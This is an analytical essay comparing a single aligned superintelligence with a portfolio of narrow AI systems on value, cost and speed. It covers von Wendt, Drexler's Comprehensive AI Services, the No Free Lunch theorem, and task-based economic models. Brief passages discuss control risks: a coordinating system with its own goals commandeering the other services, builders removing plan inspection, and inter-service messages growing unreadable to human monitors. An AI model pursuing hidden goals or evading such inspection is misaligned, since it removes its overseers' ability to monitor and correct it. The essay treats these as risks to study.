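# One aligned superintelligence or many narrow AIs: comparing value, cost and speed

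## The two paths and the claim to be tested

Artificial intelligence may bring very large benefits in medicine, science, transport and everyday work, and developers could pursue them along two broad paths. One is to build a single system that does nearly everything a human mind can do, then let it keep improving. The other is to build many specialised systems, each good at one thing, and leave people to combine them. The choice matters because many researchers think a very capable general system would be dangerous unless its builders first learned how to make it reliably do what people intend. If specialised systems could deliver most of the benefits, humanity could delay building a general one without losing much, but otherwise the delay would mean going without large benefits for longer.

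### Terms

A narrow AI is a system that its developers build and train for one domain or task. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, is the usual example, and the software that drives a driverless car is another. A narrow AI can also be a domain-specific superintelligence, meaning that it is far better than the best humans in one field only. The best chess engines, which beat every living player, are examples. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) distinguishes narrow systems by their predictable scope. A chess program will only play chess, even though it may play a move that no human foresaw.

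A portfolio is a collection of narrow AIs that together cover many domains. People may use the systems separately or link them. A hospital that uses one system to read scans and another to schedule its operating theatres has a very small portfolio.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is one system able to do, or learn to do, about the full range of human cognitive work. It could run a company or carry out original research without help. Others define the term differently. OpenAI's charter reserves it for autonomous systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work", while *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) requires only the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) finds no consensus on a definition in industry or academia.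 It sorts the definitions by whether the system must already do the tasks or only be able to learn them, and by which tasks count.

Superintelligence is AI far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive work. No such system exists. Aguirre suggests picturing it, at a minimum, as a large number of AGIs, each well beyond the top human expert, that run at a hundred times human speed and coordinate superbly.

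An aligned system reliably pursues what its developers or humanity intend, even when it is more capable than they are. For example, an aligned AI running a drug trial would report that the drug had failed even if no human could have caught it lying. Developers and humanity may want different things, so Aguirre separates an AI that obeys its user from one that acts on its own judgement for the common good. To build either kind, developers have to work out what people want and make the AI consistently act on it. Aguirre thinks the hardest part is getting a system to care about what people want rather than merely act as if it does.

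Self-improvement is AI doing the research that produces better AI, so that each improvement helps produce the next. A model that writes training data for its successor is a mild case. This process can take years when commercial success pays for better hardware, or days or weeks when AI systems write their own software tools. In March 2025, Aguirre listed the extreme version, in which AGI improves itself with no human involvement, as not yet possible.

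### Von Wendt's four claims

Karl von Wendt's 2023 essay *We don't need AGI for an amazing future* argues for the portfolio. It contains four claims, and a reader can accept some and reject others.

He begins by conceding that an aligned AGI would be worth more than any portfolio of narrow AIs. He reasons that a self-improving AGI would end up with the capabilities of every narrow AI that people could ever develop, and would very likely do things that no network of narrow systems could. This is an unusual concession from someone arguing against AGI, so his case cannot rest on the two paths being equally good.

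Von Wendt then grants that the portfolio may be harder and more expensive to build, but offers no figures. Developers would have to make each specialised system, whereas one superintelligence would make all further improvements itself. The saving depends on self-improvement working. A general system that needed human researchers for every advance would lose much of its advantage.

His third claim is that a portfolio would still give people a far better world than today's. He mentions self-driving cars, automated production and cures for most diseases, and he thinks narrow systems working with each other and with humans could achieve "almost anything", including new inventions. He compares them to cars, aircraft and household machines, which are all specialised but together would look magical to someone from the seventeenth century. The analogy is fair for the machines themselves, but people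 invented them, and people are generalists. In a portfolio, humans still have to decide which questions are worth asking and which systems to build. An AGI at merely human level might be no wiser about those decisions than they are, though it could work faster and in many copies. A superintelligence presumably would be wiser, and that added wisdom is part of what a portfolio gives up.

The same claim includes a narrower one, that the portfolio would also beat the best general AI people could build before general AI becomes uncontrollable. Someone could believe in the magical future and still doubt this, because a general system built before that point might already be very useful.

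Von Wendt's fourth claim is that developing narrow AI is the better policy while nobody knows how to align a superintelligence. He thinks a provable solution is probably impossible, but he says his argument does not depend on that. It does depend on a misaligned superintelligence being catastrophic and on narrow AI being much easier to control. He is more careful about control than his title suggests. He acknowledges that narrow AI could help someone develop weapons of mass destruction or run a police state, and that interacting narrow systems might combine into something like an AGI.

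Von Wendt illustrates the argument with hypothetical curves that are not based on data. One drawing shows self-improving AGI surpassing narrow AI in intelligence. Another plots value to humanity, which falls far below zero for misaligned AGI once its intelligence passes a certain level. The last shows the combined value of many narrow AIs continuing to rise past the level at which an AGI would have become uncontrollable. The drawings make the structure of the argument clear, but the dispute is over von Wendt's assumptions about how far the curve for many narrow AIs runs below that of an aligned superintelligence, and whether it keeps rising or flattens early.

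### The thousand-network bet

*AGI soon, but Narrow works Better* reaches nearly the same policy from the opposite view of cost. The essay, an entry for a prize that the philanthropic Future Fund offered for arguments about AI's future, bets that a thousand distinct narrow networks will outperform a "bloated, slow, single instance of an AGI" at a real business or military objective if both sides have equal training data, computing power and memory. It argues that an AGI needs longer training and more safety checks, and has to run every request through an enormous network. It also bets that once people have shown they can build AGI, they will not bother, because it will offer no performance benefit and will carry a known risk of catastrophe.

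The two essays agree that developers should build narrow systems and leave AGI alone, although von Wendt would reconsider if someone solved alignment. They disagree about cost. Von Wendt accepts that a portfolio of narrow systems may cost more and would choose it anyway because it is safer, while the other essay argues that the portfolio is better value for money even without counting safety. They also disagree about value, since von Wendt accepts that an aligned superintelligence would provide more of it.

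The cost dispute appears in the comments on *AGI soon, but Narrow works Better*. One commenter suggests that generality "may prove to be cheaper and more robust" because a developer could take an existing general model, connect it to cheap robot hardware and give it a file of rules, without training a new model. The essay's author replies that generality saved work only while humans had to prepare the data and tune the settings for each model by hand. Automated machine learning, software that designs and trains models with little human help, would remove that advantage.

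The reply deals with labour but leaves out data. Many valuable tasks have few examples to learn from, and a general model may do well on them by applying what it learned elsewhere. A bet that stipulates equal data for both sides leaves out this possibility. Limiting the AGI to a "single instance" also affects the comparison, because whoever has trained an AGI can run as many copies as the hardware allows. The essay points out that specialists mostly do better in nature, and that driverless cars outdo the average driver without trillions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). This evidence is loose, because neither example compares specialists with generalists on equal budgets.

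Figures for computing power give the bet some support. Aguirre estimates that AlphaFold used about a hundred-thousandth of the computation that went into GPT-4, OpenAI's general-purpose model of 2023. At that ratio, a thousand AlphaFolds would need one per cent of GPT-4's computation. But some tasks that look narrow need much more than AlphaFold did. Fairly small systems can drive fairly reliably, but Aguirre notes that driving reliably enough to be safe takes extensive knowledge of the world. A portfolio with many tasks like driving would therefore cost far more than one made up mostly of tasks like protein prediction.

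### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

The distinction between narrow and general AI leaves out some of what makes a system valuable or dangerous. Aguirre, a physicist who wants governments to block AI that combines superhuman intelligence, generality and autonomy, classifies systems by those three properties instead. Strong autonomy means a system can carry out, or could easily be made to carry out, many-step tasks or complex real-world actions without significant human oversight. Strong generality means it has a wide range of uses, including tasks it wasn't trained for, and a significant ability to learn new ones. Strong intelligence means it matches human experts at the tasks it does best or, if it is a general system, across a broad range of tasks.

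Aguirre counts AlphaFold as strong in intelligence and autonomous vehicles as strong in autonomy, with both lacking generality. The other entries below come from applying his definitions. The frontier model is GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026.

| System | Autonomy | Generality | Intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold | Weak: it makes predictions and people act on them | Weak | Strong |
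| Driverless car | Strong | Weak | Strong only if it drives as well as an expert human |
| GPT-6 Astra | Strong on the definition's wording, but unreliable in long workflows | Strong | Strong in many fields, uneven across professional work |

The last row is based on scores from 吴 (2026), a Chinese article titled *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？* ("What would it take for AGI to have really arrived?"). GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer. It scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, which is closer to real office processes, and 59.3% on a set of complex professional tasks.

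A model can therefore come close to being strong in all three properties and still fall short of AGI. The thresholds identify systems that require great care, which is a lower bar than being able to do about the full range of human cognitive work.

### Where the models of 2026 fit

A general-purpose model is a broad system that does many kinds of work and need not be AGI or superintelligence. GPT-6 Astra is one, though OpenAI has encouraged a grander description. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, ended the launch briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era". Asked whether the company was formally declaring AGI, he called the term a "mission concept or spiritual concept". The model's most striking score came from the ARC Prize test of learning in unfamiliar environments. It scored 99.9% with OpenAI software that let it carry its reasoning from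 one request to the next, and 62.7% in the standard set-up, so part of the ability lay in the system around the model. The ARC Prize team said it was not claiming the model was AGI, as 吴 reports.

Hendrycks and colleagues had found a similar unevenness a year earlier. They adapted tests that psychologists use on people, weighted ten abilities equally, and gave GPT-5 57% of the score required for AGI. It got full marks in mathematics and zero for storing new long-term memories. Newer models have scored higher. Even 100% would mean matching one educated adult, a much smaller achievement than the superintelligence von Wendt has in mind.

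Models like these lie between the two paths. They are far too broad to count as narrow AI, but a developer can train one further for a single job and add it to something like a portfolio. Aguirre describes a design in which a developer spends half the computing budget on general training and half on very high ability in a few fields.

Evidence about today's general-purpose models therefore bears on AGI only indirectly. If a general-purpose model reads scans better than a specialist model, breadth helps at today's level of ability, but it may help more or less at higher levels. If it reads them worse, a later AGI could still do better than the specialist. The money spent on general-purpose models so far has not produced an aligned AGI, so it doesn't show what one would cost. Good behaviour from a model that humans can still check is also weak evidence about a model whose work they could no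 longer follow. The evidence bears more directly on von Wendt's narrower claim, that a portfolio would outdo general AI that people can still control.

### What to compare

Testing the claim means comparing four quantities on each path.

One quantity to compare is the benefit people would get from each path if it worked, whether that produced an aligned superintelligence or a mature portfolio of narrow AIs. Von Wendt says superintelligence would be more beneficial but doesn't say by how much, and how much risk would be worth taking for the extra benefit depends on the size of that difference.

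The chance that the AGI path works depends on alignment as well as engineering. A highly capable AGI that pursues the wrong goals is a failure, possibly an irreversible one. A portfolio of narrow AIs can also fail if programmes never become reliable enough to use, if people misuse them, or if the systems interact in unplanned ways.

Cost covers research staff, data, computing power and testing. For the portfolio, it also includes joining the systems together and preventing anyone from building AGI in the meantime. For AGI, it also includes the alignment work, and nobody knows how much that would cost.

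The last quantity is time. A benefit that arrives thirty years late is worth less, and to some people it is worth nothing. Aguirre accepts that cures for all diseases would take longer without AGI, and calls this "a real cost". He adds that almost everyone will still share in the rewards if humanity waits until AGI is safe. This claim leaves out the people who die before it arrives.

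## Theoretical arguments for one general system and for many specialised ones

Von Wendt concedes that an aligned AGI would be worth more than any portfolio of narrow AIs, mainly because it could improve itself. Theorists disagree about whether self-improvement requires a general system. They also disagree about whether handling many tasks makes a system better or worse at each one. The answer affects both what a portfolio can do and what it costs.

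### The case for one general system

The argument from self-improvement dates back to the statistician I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human in all intellectual activities. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design better ones still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make". He also worried about whether the machine would be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control, an early statement of the alignment problem.

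Good's argument gives a reason to expect improvement to start, but not to expect it to go far. If the first round of redesign adds ten points of ability and each later round adds half as much as the one before, the total gain never passes twenty points. An explosion needs gains that don't shrink so quickly, and Good's premises don't establish that. The argument also doesn't by itself favour a general system, because a machine that beat people at designing AI could start the same process even if it were very bad at everything else.

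Other arguments for generality would hold even if self-improvement stalled. One is that knowledge from one field helps in another. *Book Review* (2019), the blogger Scott Alexander's assessment of a rival theory, gives the example of planning a defence against nuclear attack. There are few past cases, so a specialist trained only on nuclear attacks would have almost nothing to learn from. People fall back on common sense, which they presumably have because they understand thousands of subjects "from gardening to ballistics". *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), by the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo, argues that humans use mostly the same mental faculties for most of what they do. If many AI systems turn out to need similar faculties, it would probably be cheaper to build those once.

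Some problems are also hard to divide among specialised systems. Ngo gives his own essay as an example. To write it, he had to keep in mind, and keep revising, an overall impression of another researcher's ideas that he had formed through conversations and reading. He doesn't see how that work could be split between a service that understands ideas and one that writes essays. Drug design is hard to divide too, because a change that makes a molecule bind better may also make it toxic or impossible to manufacture, so the right answer in chemistry depends on answers in other fields.

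The last argument for a general system is that nobody has to specify its tasks in advance. Bostrom and Yudkowsky, in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, compare narrow programs to animals. Bees build hives and beavers build dams, but neither can learn to do what the other does, whereas a human can learn both by watching them. People have also walked on the Moon, although none of their ancestors had to deal with a vacuum. With a portfolio of narrow systems, someone has to notice that one is missing and have it built.

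Bostrom and Yudkowsky argue that generality also makes a system harder to make safe. A toaster's designer can list the ways it might fail, but the builders of a general system can't, because it will act in situations no one has foreseen. They would have to verify what the system is trying to do rather than check each thing it might do.

### Comprehensive AI Services

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler accepts that AI could improve itself explosively but denies that this requires a general agent. He calls his model Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS). A service is a system that performs a bounded task, such as translating a document, with bounded resources and in bounded time.

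Drexler assumes that advances in AI will let people automate any human task, a piece at a time. He argues that this includes the parts of AI research that people still do, so each piece of automation will speed up work on the next. The research process as a whole improves, without any program having to rewrite itself. Drexler points out that the work divides fairly easily. Designing training algorithms, building benchmarks, searching for network designs and designing chips are loosely connected jobs, and none of them requires universal competence. By 2019 researchers already had programs that searched for better network designs, though people still had to define the range of designs to search.

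The model is "comprehensive" because one of its services is making new services. Suppose a city wants a system to inspect its bridges. One service would interpret the request and ask for clarification. Others would propose designs, build and test the system, then monitor and upgrade it in use. The city would receive a stable product that contains no machinery for building AI. Developers could also pool the experience of every copy, as they can with driverless cars, and test each new version before releasing it.

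If Drexler is right, a portfolio could also spare people from having to make each system themselves, which is the advantage von Wendt credits to superintelligence. But the argument depends mostly on its opening assumption. These steps offer little to persuade anyone who thinks narrow tools will never learn to judge which research problems are worth pursuing.

Drexler's services can also combine a narrow task with broad knowledge. He thinks an excellent translation system would benefit from a deep knowledge of psychology, history, chemistry and engineering, and he sees no danger in that as long as the system only translates. A portfolio of such services would lose much less of the benefit of shared knowledge than a portfolio of systems like AlphaFold, but each service would cost more to train.

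### Replies to Drexler

Like Drexler, Rohin Shah (2019) expects services to precede AGI. In a summary also titled *Reframing Superintelligence*, he argues that structured approaches tend to work sooner and need less computing power. Once someone can build a single integrated agent, however, he expects it to outperform the services at most tasks. He bases this on computer vision and language processing, where systems trained end to end, as a whole and on the final result, outperformed systems assembled from separately designed parts.

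Drexler replied by email that a unified agent seems simpler and more efficient only because people have hidden its mechanism in an opaque box. This is a fair answer to the claim that integration eliminates work, but a weaker one to Shah, who can accept that an integrated system needs just as many parts and still expect training to arrange them better than engineers would. Ngo, who makes that case directly, has no objection to modules but thinks a system will be uncompetitive if people can understand the role of every module, because people don't know how the best thinking divides into parts.

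A commenter on Shah's summary describes a compromise. A language service could supply a translator, a keyboard corrector and several text classifiers, and each could send back its errors to improve the shared service. Shah broadly agreed that this was possible, but warned that the signals passing between the services would become harder for people to read. The services would gain some of the advantages of integration but lose some of the transparency that made them attractive.

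Another commenter, Wei Dai, asked how anyone would build a service that predicts the disruption a new technology will cause. There is little data to train on, and the next technology may not resemble the last. A general reasoner might manage it, but it could also replace many of the narrow services. Shah had no design for such a service. Dai also asked why someone couldn't create an AGI by connecting a service that makes plans to one that carries them out and giving both internet access. Shah replied that people could still inspect the plans. Inspection is a real safeguard, but Dai was imagining a builder who had removed it in a hurry.

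Alexander is more sympathetic. He notes that evolution had to fit running, lifting and fighting into one body, while engineers could build the car, the crane and the gun separately and got better results that way. He sees no obvious reason for minds to be different. But he expects some pressure to build agents eventually, because a service that only extends patterns in its training data would be less effective than an agent that could invent new strategies.

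Alexander also reads Drexler as expecting human researchers to keep combining the results of AI research services, with full automation a project that "wouldn't be anybody's first choice". If so, a portfolio of specialised systems could improve only as fast as its human researchers worked. But Drexler's own text treats complete automation of AI research as the natural end of the trend, in which case the basic research could run at machine speed while people guided and monitored it from outside.

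### What language models changed

Drexler published his report just before large language models became central to the field. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* (2023) argues that it therefore missed foundation models, which developers train once on broad data and then adapt to many uses. The post describes the impression the report had left, that developers would train a separate model from scratch for each task in the economy.

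In the discussion of that post, one commenter argued that events had favoured the unified picture. Drexler had described parts that people could combine like ordinary software, but instead there were "three big labs with three big foundation models", whose copies all had the same memories and much the same values. The post's author replied that GPT-4 was still a bounded service that did not collude with its copies, and that human assistants are general too, yet people still divide their labour. Both points are sound, since the first concerns the technology, which had become more general than Drexler's readers expected, and the second concerns how people used it, which still looked a good deal like a market in services.

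Drexler reached a similar view when he revisited the report after GPT-4. He had imagined specialised services running on specialised systems, but a single technology could now translate, write code and answer medical questions. He accepted that this significantly but not decisively weakened his argument that a unified system would be too complex to build. He still knew of no persuasive argument that a powerful single agent would be worth more than a well-organised set of task-focused ones. He concluded that generality makes specialisation easier, because developers can adapt a broad model to a particular job with little extra training.

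That lesson supports the case for the portfolio on cost. But if the cheapest way to make a hundred specialists is to adapt one broad model a hundred times, the portfolio's builders need a general-purpose model first.

### The No Free Lunch theorem

Goldfeder and colleagues, who include the deep-learning pioneer Yann LeCun, think the field should specialise anyway, and they begin from a theorem. In 1997 Wolpert and Macready proved what researchers call the No Free Lunch theorem. Take a finite set of possible inputs and a finite set of possible outputs, and consider every function *f* that maps one to the other. Let two search methods, *a* and *b*, each try *m* different inputs, and write *d* for the list of outputs a method finds. Then

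Σ P(*d* | *f*, *m*, *a*) = Σ P(*d* | *f*, *m*, *b*),

where each sum runs over every possible *f*. In words, if every conceivable problem counts equally, all methods perform equally well on average.

A version for learning is easier to picture. Suppose three patients take a drug and each either responds or doesn't, which gives eight possible patterns. A program is given the first two results and has to predict the third. Two patterns always fit those results, and the third patient responds in exactly one of them. Averaged over all eight patterns, even a sophisticated program is right only half the time, which is no better than flipping a coin.

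In a real hospital the program would do better than the coin, because patients with the same illness often respond alike, so the eight patterns are not equally likely. Neighbouring points in a photograph likewise tend to have similar colours, and the same physics holds in a laboratory and on a building site. A method that exploits such regularities will do well on problems that have them and, the theorem implies, correspondingly badly on others, but those others can be patternless problems that nobody needs to solve.

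The theorem applies to specialists as well as generalists, so a protein specialist has the same average performance over all possible problems as any other method. It therefore doesn't show that specialists beat generalists. Which does better on the problems people actually have depends on how those problems resemble one another, which the theorem doesn't address.

Goldfeder and colleagues' argument is stronger against definitions of AGI that demand ability at anything computable, since no finite system could meet them. But they don't claim that every kind of AGI is impossible. They reject the standard that Hendrycks and colleagues set, the abilities of a well-educated adult, because they argue that human ability isn't truly general and so calling it AGI is inconsistent. A system could meet that standard and be very useful whatever people called it.

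Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, publicly objected that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He argues that the human brain is general because it could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real people have limited time, memory and attention, and can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. That is true, but most of the tasks a portfolio would take over from people are among the problems people can handle.

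### Limited resources and transfer between tasks

Goldfeder and colleagues argue from limited resources that a developer who spends a whole budget on one task should get a better result at that task than one who divides the same budget among many. This argument does not depend on the theorem.

This argument is stronger when the tasks have more in common. In an invented example, each of 100 tasks needs 90 units of training on shared material, such as language and how physical objects behave, and 10 units on material specific to that task. Training 100 separate systems takes 10,000 units, while a single system that learns the shared material once needs 90 + 1,000 = 1,090. If only 10 units are shared and 90 are specific, the single system needs 9,010 units, only about 10% fewer than the separate systems.

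The sum leaves out negative transfer, the harm that learning one task does to performance on another. Training adjusts a network's parameters slightly after each batch of examples. If two tasks push the same parameter in opposite directions, each undoes some of the other's progress. Tasks can also compete for the network's limited capacity. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that learning several tasks together can help when the tasks share an underlying structure. But they think the harm is serious enough that a system asked to fold both proteins and laundry would not match a protein specialist at folding proteins, "unless it internally recovers specialization".

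That exception is broad. The paper points out that some large models already send each input to a specialised subset of their parameters. It treats this as an admission that uniform generality doesn't work, and that may be right. But developers build and train such a model as one system. Its success is evidence for specialised parts, which an AGI could also have, but only weak evidence for separate narrow AIs.

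Much the same is true of their point about planning. Some planning problems are intractable in the worst case, but an agent that deals with only one kind of environment can use that environment's structure to avoid the worst cases. A general system could do this too if it recognised which kind of problem it was facing.

Positive transfer probably matters most for tasks that have few examples and overlap with others, as in Alexander's nuclear example. Negative transfer should matter most for tasks that have plenty of their own data and little in common with the rest, as with protein folding and laundry. A commenter on Shah's summary suggested testing this by training one network to play Mario and another to translate Greek, connecting their inner layers, and seeing how strong the connections become. Theory alone can't establish which effect is larger, and the answer is likely to differ between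 fields, so a portfolio could match or beat a general system in some fields and do much worse in others.

### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

Goldfeder and colleagues propose Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI) as a goal in place of AGI. An SAI could adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and could also adapt to useful tasks outside the human range. They would measure it by how quickly it acquires new skills rather than by its score on a fixed list of tests, because the list of possible skills is endless.

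Despite the paper's title, the system it describes is an AGI rather than a portfolio of narrow AIs, under any definition of AGI that includes learning, because it can learn to beat people at anything they do. Once it had learned enough, it would be a superintelligence. The paper rejects a single architecture for everything and expects a hierarchy of different models. But it also argues that fast specialisation depends on the whole system acquiring generic knowledge from unlabelled data and building a world model, an internal simulation that it can use for planning. This argument relies on positive transfer. It supports specialised skills built on general learning, so it gives little help to von Wendt, who wants to do without the general learner.

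### Societies of small models

A proposal from Princeton comes closer to a true portfolio. In *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI*, Belova, Kansal and colleagues (2026) propose "societies" of domain-specific superintelligences, partly because they expect small models to use far less energy. They believe that large language models reason deeply only in mathematics and coding, because those fields already have rigorous abstractions, such as formal proof and programming languages. GPT-6 Astra scores much higher in advanced mathematics than in office work, which fits this explanation but also a simpler one, that answers in mathematics are easier to check and so easier to train on.

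The proposed remedy is to build the missing abstractions first. For medicine, this might mean a knowledge graph, which maps relations such as which drugs act on which proteins and which proteins matter in which diseases. A program would follow paths through the graph to generate training problems whose answers developers can verify. A small language model, perhaps of 3 to 32 billion parameters, would then train on those problems and on carefully chosen texts. It should learn to combine facts as well as recall them.

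Another small model, this one general-purpose, would act as the orchestrator. It might split a question about a new medicine between a legal model and a biochemistry model, which would reconcile their findings. An organisation could replace one expert without retraining the others. Belova and colleagues think that such a society, with a growing library of experts and a better orchestrator, could approach the breadth of AGI and make a single giant model unnecessary.

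They also have a theoretical argument for modules. In a single undivided network, the number of examples needed for reliable generalisation tends to grow with the task's effective number of dimensions. A modular network can avoid much of that growth, and on controlled benchmarks a constant number of examples can be enough even when the inputs have many dimensions. But the modules have to match the real structure of the task, so Ngo's objection applies here too, because a division of labour that people design is only as good as their understanding of the work. People know the structure of geometry and formal proof well, but they mostly don't know that of management or diplomacy, and nobody has a knowledge graph of either that is close to complete.

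### Whether a coordinated portfolio is still narrow

The orchestrator complicates the comparison because it has to work across every subject that the society covers, even though Belova and colleagues describe it as lightweight. To handle the question about the medicine, it has to recognise that the question has a legal side, decide what to ask each expert, and respond sensibly if their answers conflict. Ngo expects a coordinator for large projects to need much more than that, including a broad understanding of the world, superhuman planning and the ability to follow a plan over long periods. If such a coordinator had goals of its own, it could use all the other systems to pursue them.

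A system trained only to coordinate others is not narrow if it takes any request and directs a thousand experts. Aguirre's test for a narrow system is that its scope is predictable, and this system's scope is not. Ngo guesses that Drexler would break the coordinator into bounded services, which may work where the projects are familiar. But a collection that can build whatever service it lacks also has an unpredictable scope. Shah calls such a collection generally intelligent as an aggregate, and that seems right. CAIS in its complete form shows how general intelligence might exist without a single agent in charge, but it doesn't show that people can do without general intelligence.

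How narrow a portfolio of AI systems remains depends on who or what coordinates it. If people do, each system keeps to its own domain, but the work can go no faster than people can coordinate it. A fixed directory that sends scans to one program and contracts to another also keeps the portfolio narrow, but it can't handle a problem that nobody foresaw. A small general-purpose model can attempt such problems, but its mistakes in dividing them up will limit what the specialised systems achieve. A planner better than any human at coordinating the systems would effectively make the whole collection an AGI.

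An advocate of the portfolio therefore can't claim both the discoveries that a superhuman planner might make and the safety of human coordinators. If the coordinator is a general-purpose model, the portfolio's budget should include the cost of developing it, and of aligning it if it is powerful. A coordinated portfolio would still be less dangerous than a single AGI, because people can monitor which experts the coordinator consults and read the messages between them, provided that nobody trains the parts together until the messages become unreadable. Despite his doubts, Ngo thinks a superintelligence made of services would be significantly less likely to cause an existential catastrophe than a unified one.

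Von Wendt's claim best fits an arrangement in which people do the coordinating. Every project that crosses fields then has to wait for human judgement at some point, and the value of the portfolio depends on how much those human steps hold back everything else.

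## Economic models of how much value partial automation captures

When people coordinate a portfolio of AIs, the machines may work much faster than the people. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, gives the example of a computer that can invert a matrix almost instantly but needs a person to decide which matrix to invert. Economists call such a step a weak link, meaning an essential task that limits total output however well the other tasks are done. The standard example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 because cold weather had made its rubber seals brittle, a failure that better engines would not have prevented.

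*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2019) applied this idea to AI and connected it with cost disease, a pattern the economist William Baumol described in the 1960s. When machines make some goods much cheaper, people spend a growing share of their income on whatever machines have not improved. Farming, for instance, became far more productive, and its share of the economy shrank towards zero. If AI follows the same pattern, the work it does well will make up a shrinking share of the economy, and growth will depend on the work it can't do.

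### The task model

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, put numbers on this. They treat output as the product of many tasks. Within a task, people and machines can replace each other, and a firm uses whichever is cheaper. Between tasks, replacement is much harder, because a hospital that takes twice as many X-rays can't make do with half the nurses. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. Total output is

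Y = (Σ αᵢ Yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1)),

where Yᵢ is the amount of task *i* that gets done and αᵢ is its importance. When σ is below 1, every task is a weak link.

The formula is easiest to follow at σ = 1/2, where it becomes 1/Y = Σ αᵢ/Yᵢ. The times taken by the stages of a journey add up in the same way. If a ferry crossing takes a third of the travelling time and becomes instantaneous, a traveller can make one and a half journeys in the time one used to take, and no further improvement to the ferry will help. With a lower σ, the gain is smaller. At σ = 1 or above, the limit disappears, and an infinite amount of one task is enough for infinite output.

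Jones and Tonetti set σ at 0.3, based on studies of how easily firms swap machines for workers, which give values between about 0.3 and 0.7. They treat those values as an upper bound because some of the swapping comes from machines taking over new tasks. A chip now has about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet the share of private business income that goes to computing fell from 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%. This also suggests a low σ, which would make computing's share fall as computing became abundant and cheap while the things it works with stayed scarce.

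### The gain if nothing else changes

The important quantity for a portfolio is its coverage, *s*, the cost-weighted share of valuable tasks that it can perform. We assume that the portfolio performs those tasks with infinite productivity, which is very generous but keeps the algebra short.

Each group of tasks contributes a term to the sum in the formula, and in a competitive market the term's share of the sum equals the group's share of total cost. When σ is below 1, the power (σ−1)/σ is negative, so an infinite quantity raised to it is zero. The portfolio's tasks therefore drop out, leaving 1−*s* of the original sum. Raising what is left to the power σ/(σ−1) shows how much output grows:

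new output ÷ old output = (1/(1−*s*))^(σ/(1−σ)).

Software makes up about 2% of the US economy. With σ = 0.3, unlimited free software would raise output by less than 1%. Jones and Tonetti also consider all the work that someone could do remotely at a computer. Workers receive about two-thirds of national income, and if half of that pays for such work, it accounts for a third of national income (*s* = 1/3). With σ still at 0.3, an unlimited free supply of this work would multiply output by about 1.19 (the paper prints 1.18). With σ = 0.75, which is higher than any estimate they cite, it would multiply output by 3.38.

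Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) reports the same 19% gain from the published version of Jones's essay, but with cognitive labour making up half of all inputs. With that share, the formula gives 19% if σ is 0.2. Lowering σ from 0.3 to 0.2 therefore cancels the benefit of automating another sixth of the economy.

A mature portfolio might cover far more than office work. Jones and Tonetti suggest that people may keep some tasks for decades, such as helping a dementia patient through the night, rewiring a renovated building or running a kindergarten class. If those tasks make up 5% of costs, *s* is 95% and output rises by a factor of about 3.6. That would be a great improvement, but it is modest for an economy in which 95% of all work is done at no cost.

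### If people and machines move to the remaining work

The formula leaves out what happens to the people and machines that the portfolio replaces. If AI did all the world's accounting for nothing, the accountants would be free to do something else. Suppose that everyone and everything freed in this way moves to the remaining tasks and is just as productive there as whoever does them already. Those tasks used to take 1−*s* of all inputs and now take all of them, so their output grows by a factor of 1/(1−*s*). Multiplying that by the earlier result gives

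new output ÷ old output = (1/(1−*s*))^(1/(1−σ)).

This high-end case extends Jones and Tonetti's calculation, and its figures are not theirs. But their appendix derives the same exponent for the effect of automation on labour's productivity in a simplified economy where people are equally good at every task.

| Coverage | Nothing moves, σ = 0.3 | Nothing moves, σ = 0.75 | Everything moves, σ = 0.3 |
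|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.01 | 1.06 | 1.03 |
| 1/3 | 1.19 | 3.38 | 1.8 |
| 80% | 2.0 | 125 | 10 |
| 95% | 3.6 | 8,000 | 72 |
| 99% | 7.2 | 1,000,000 | 720 |

At 95% coverage, reallocation makes a twentyfold difference. The true figure probably lies well inside the range from 3.6 to 72, because only some accountants would make good nurses, training and licensing take time, and spare data centres can't do nursing work. On the other hand, neither case includes the extra investment a richer economy can make.

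Coverage matters just as much, especially near the top. In *Weak point in "most important century"* (2021), Karnofsky wrote that the weakest point in his argument that AI could transform the century was the possibility that AI might automate only 99% of what scientific and technological progress requires. In the upper case, going from 95% to 99% multiplies output by ten. For a portfolio of narrow AIs, those last few points may include the human judgement needed to make the systems work together, which could be a small part of the wage bill and still limit everything else.

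Whether a portfolio would reach such high coverage depends partly on where developers put their effort. Farboodi, Koh and Xia's *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) offers a hopeful model in which machines improve as they gather data. When tasks are weak links, investors favour those with little data, because they hold back the rest, and automation keeps spreading. If tasks could easily replace one another, investment might instead concentrate in a few data-rich fields and stay there.

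*AI and Scale* (Lashkari, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that training or adapting a model for a task has a fixed cost, so the task is worth automating only if people do enough of it. For example, a hypothetical system that costs a million dollars to train and saves one dollar per use would be worth building to read X-rays but not to restore church organs. This is an obstacle for a portfolio of narrow AIs, because each added task has its own fixed cost and an economy has a great many small tasks. Adapting a broad model to each job, as Drexler suggests, would lower that cost.

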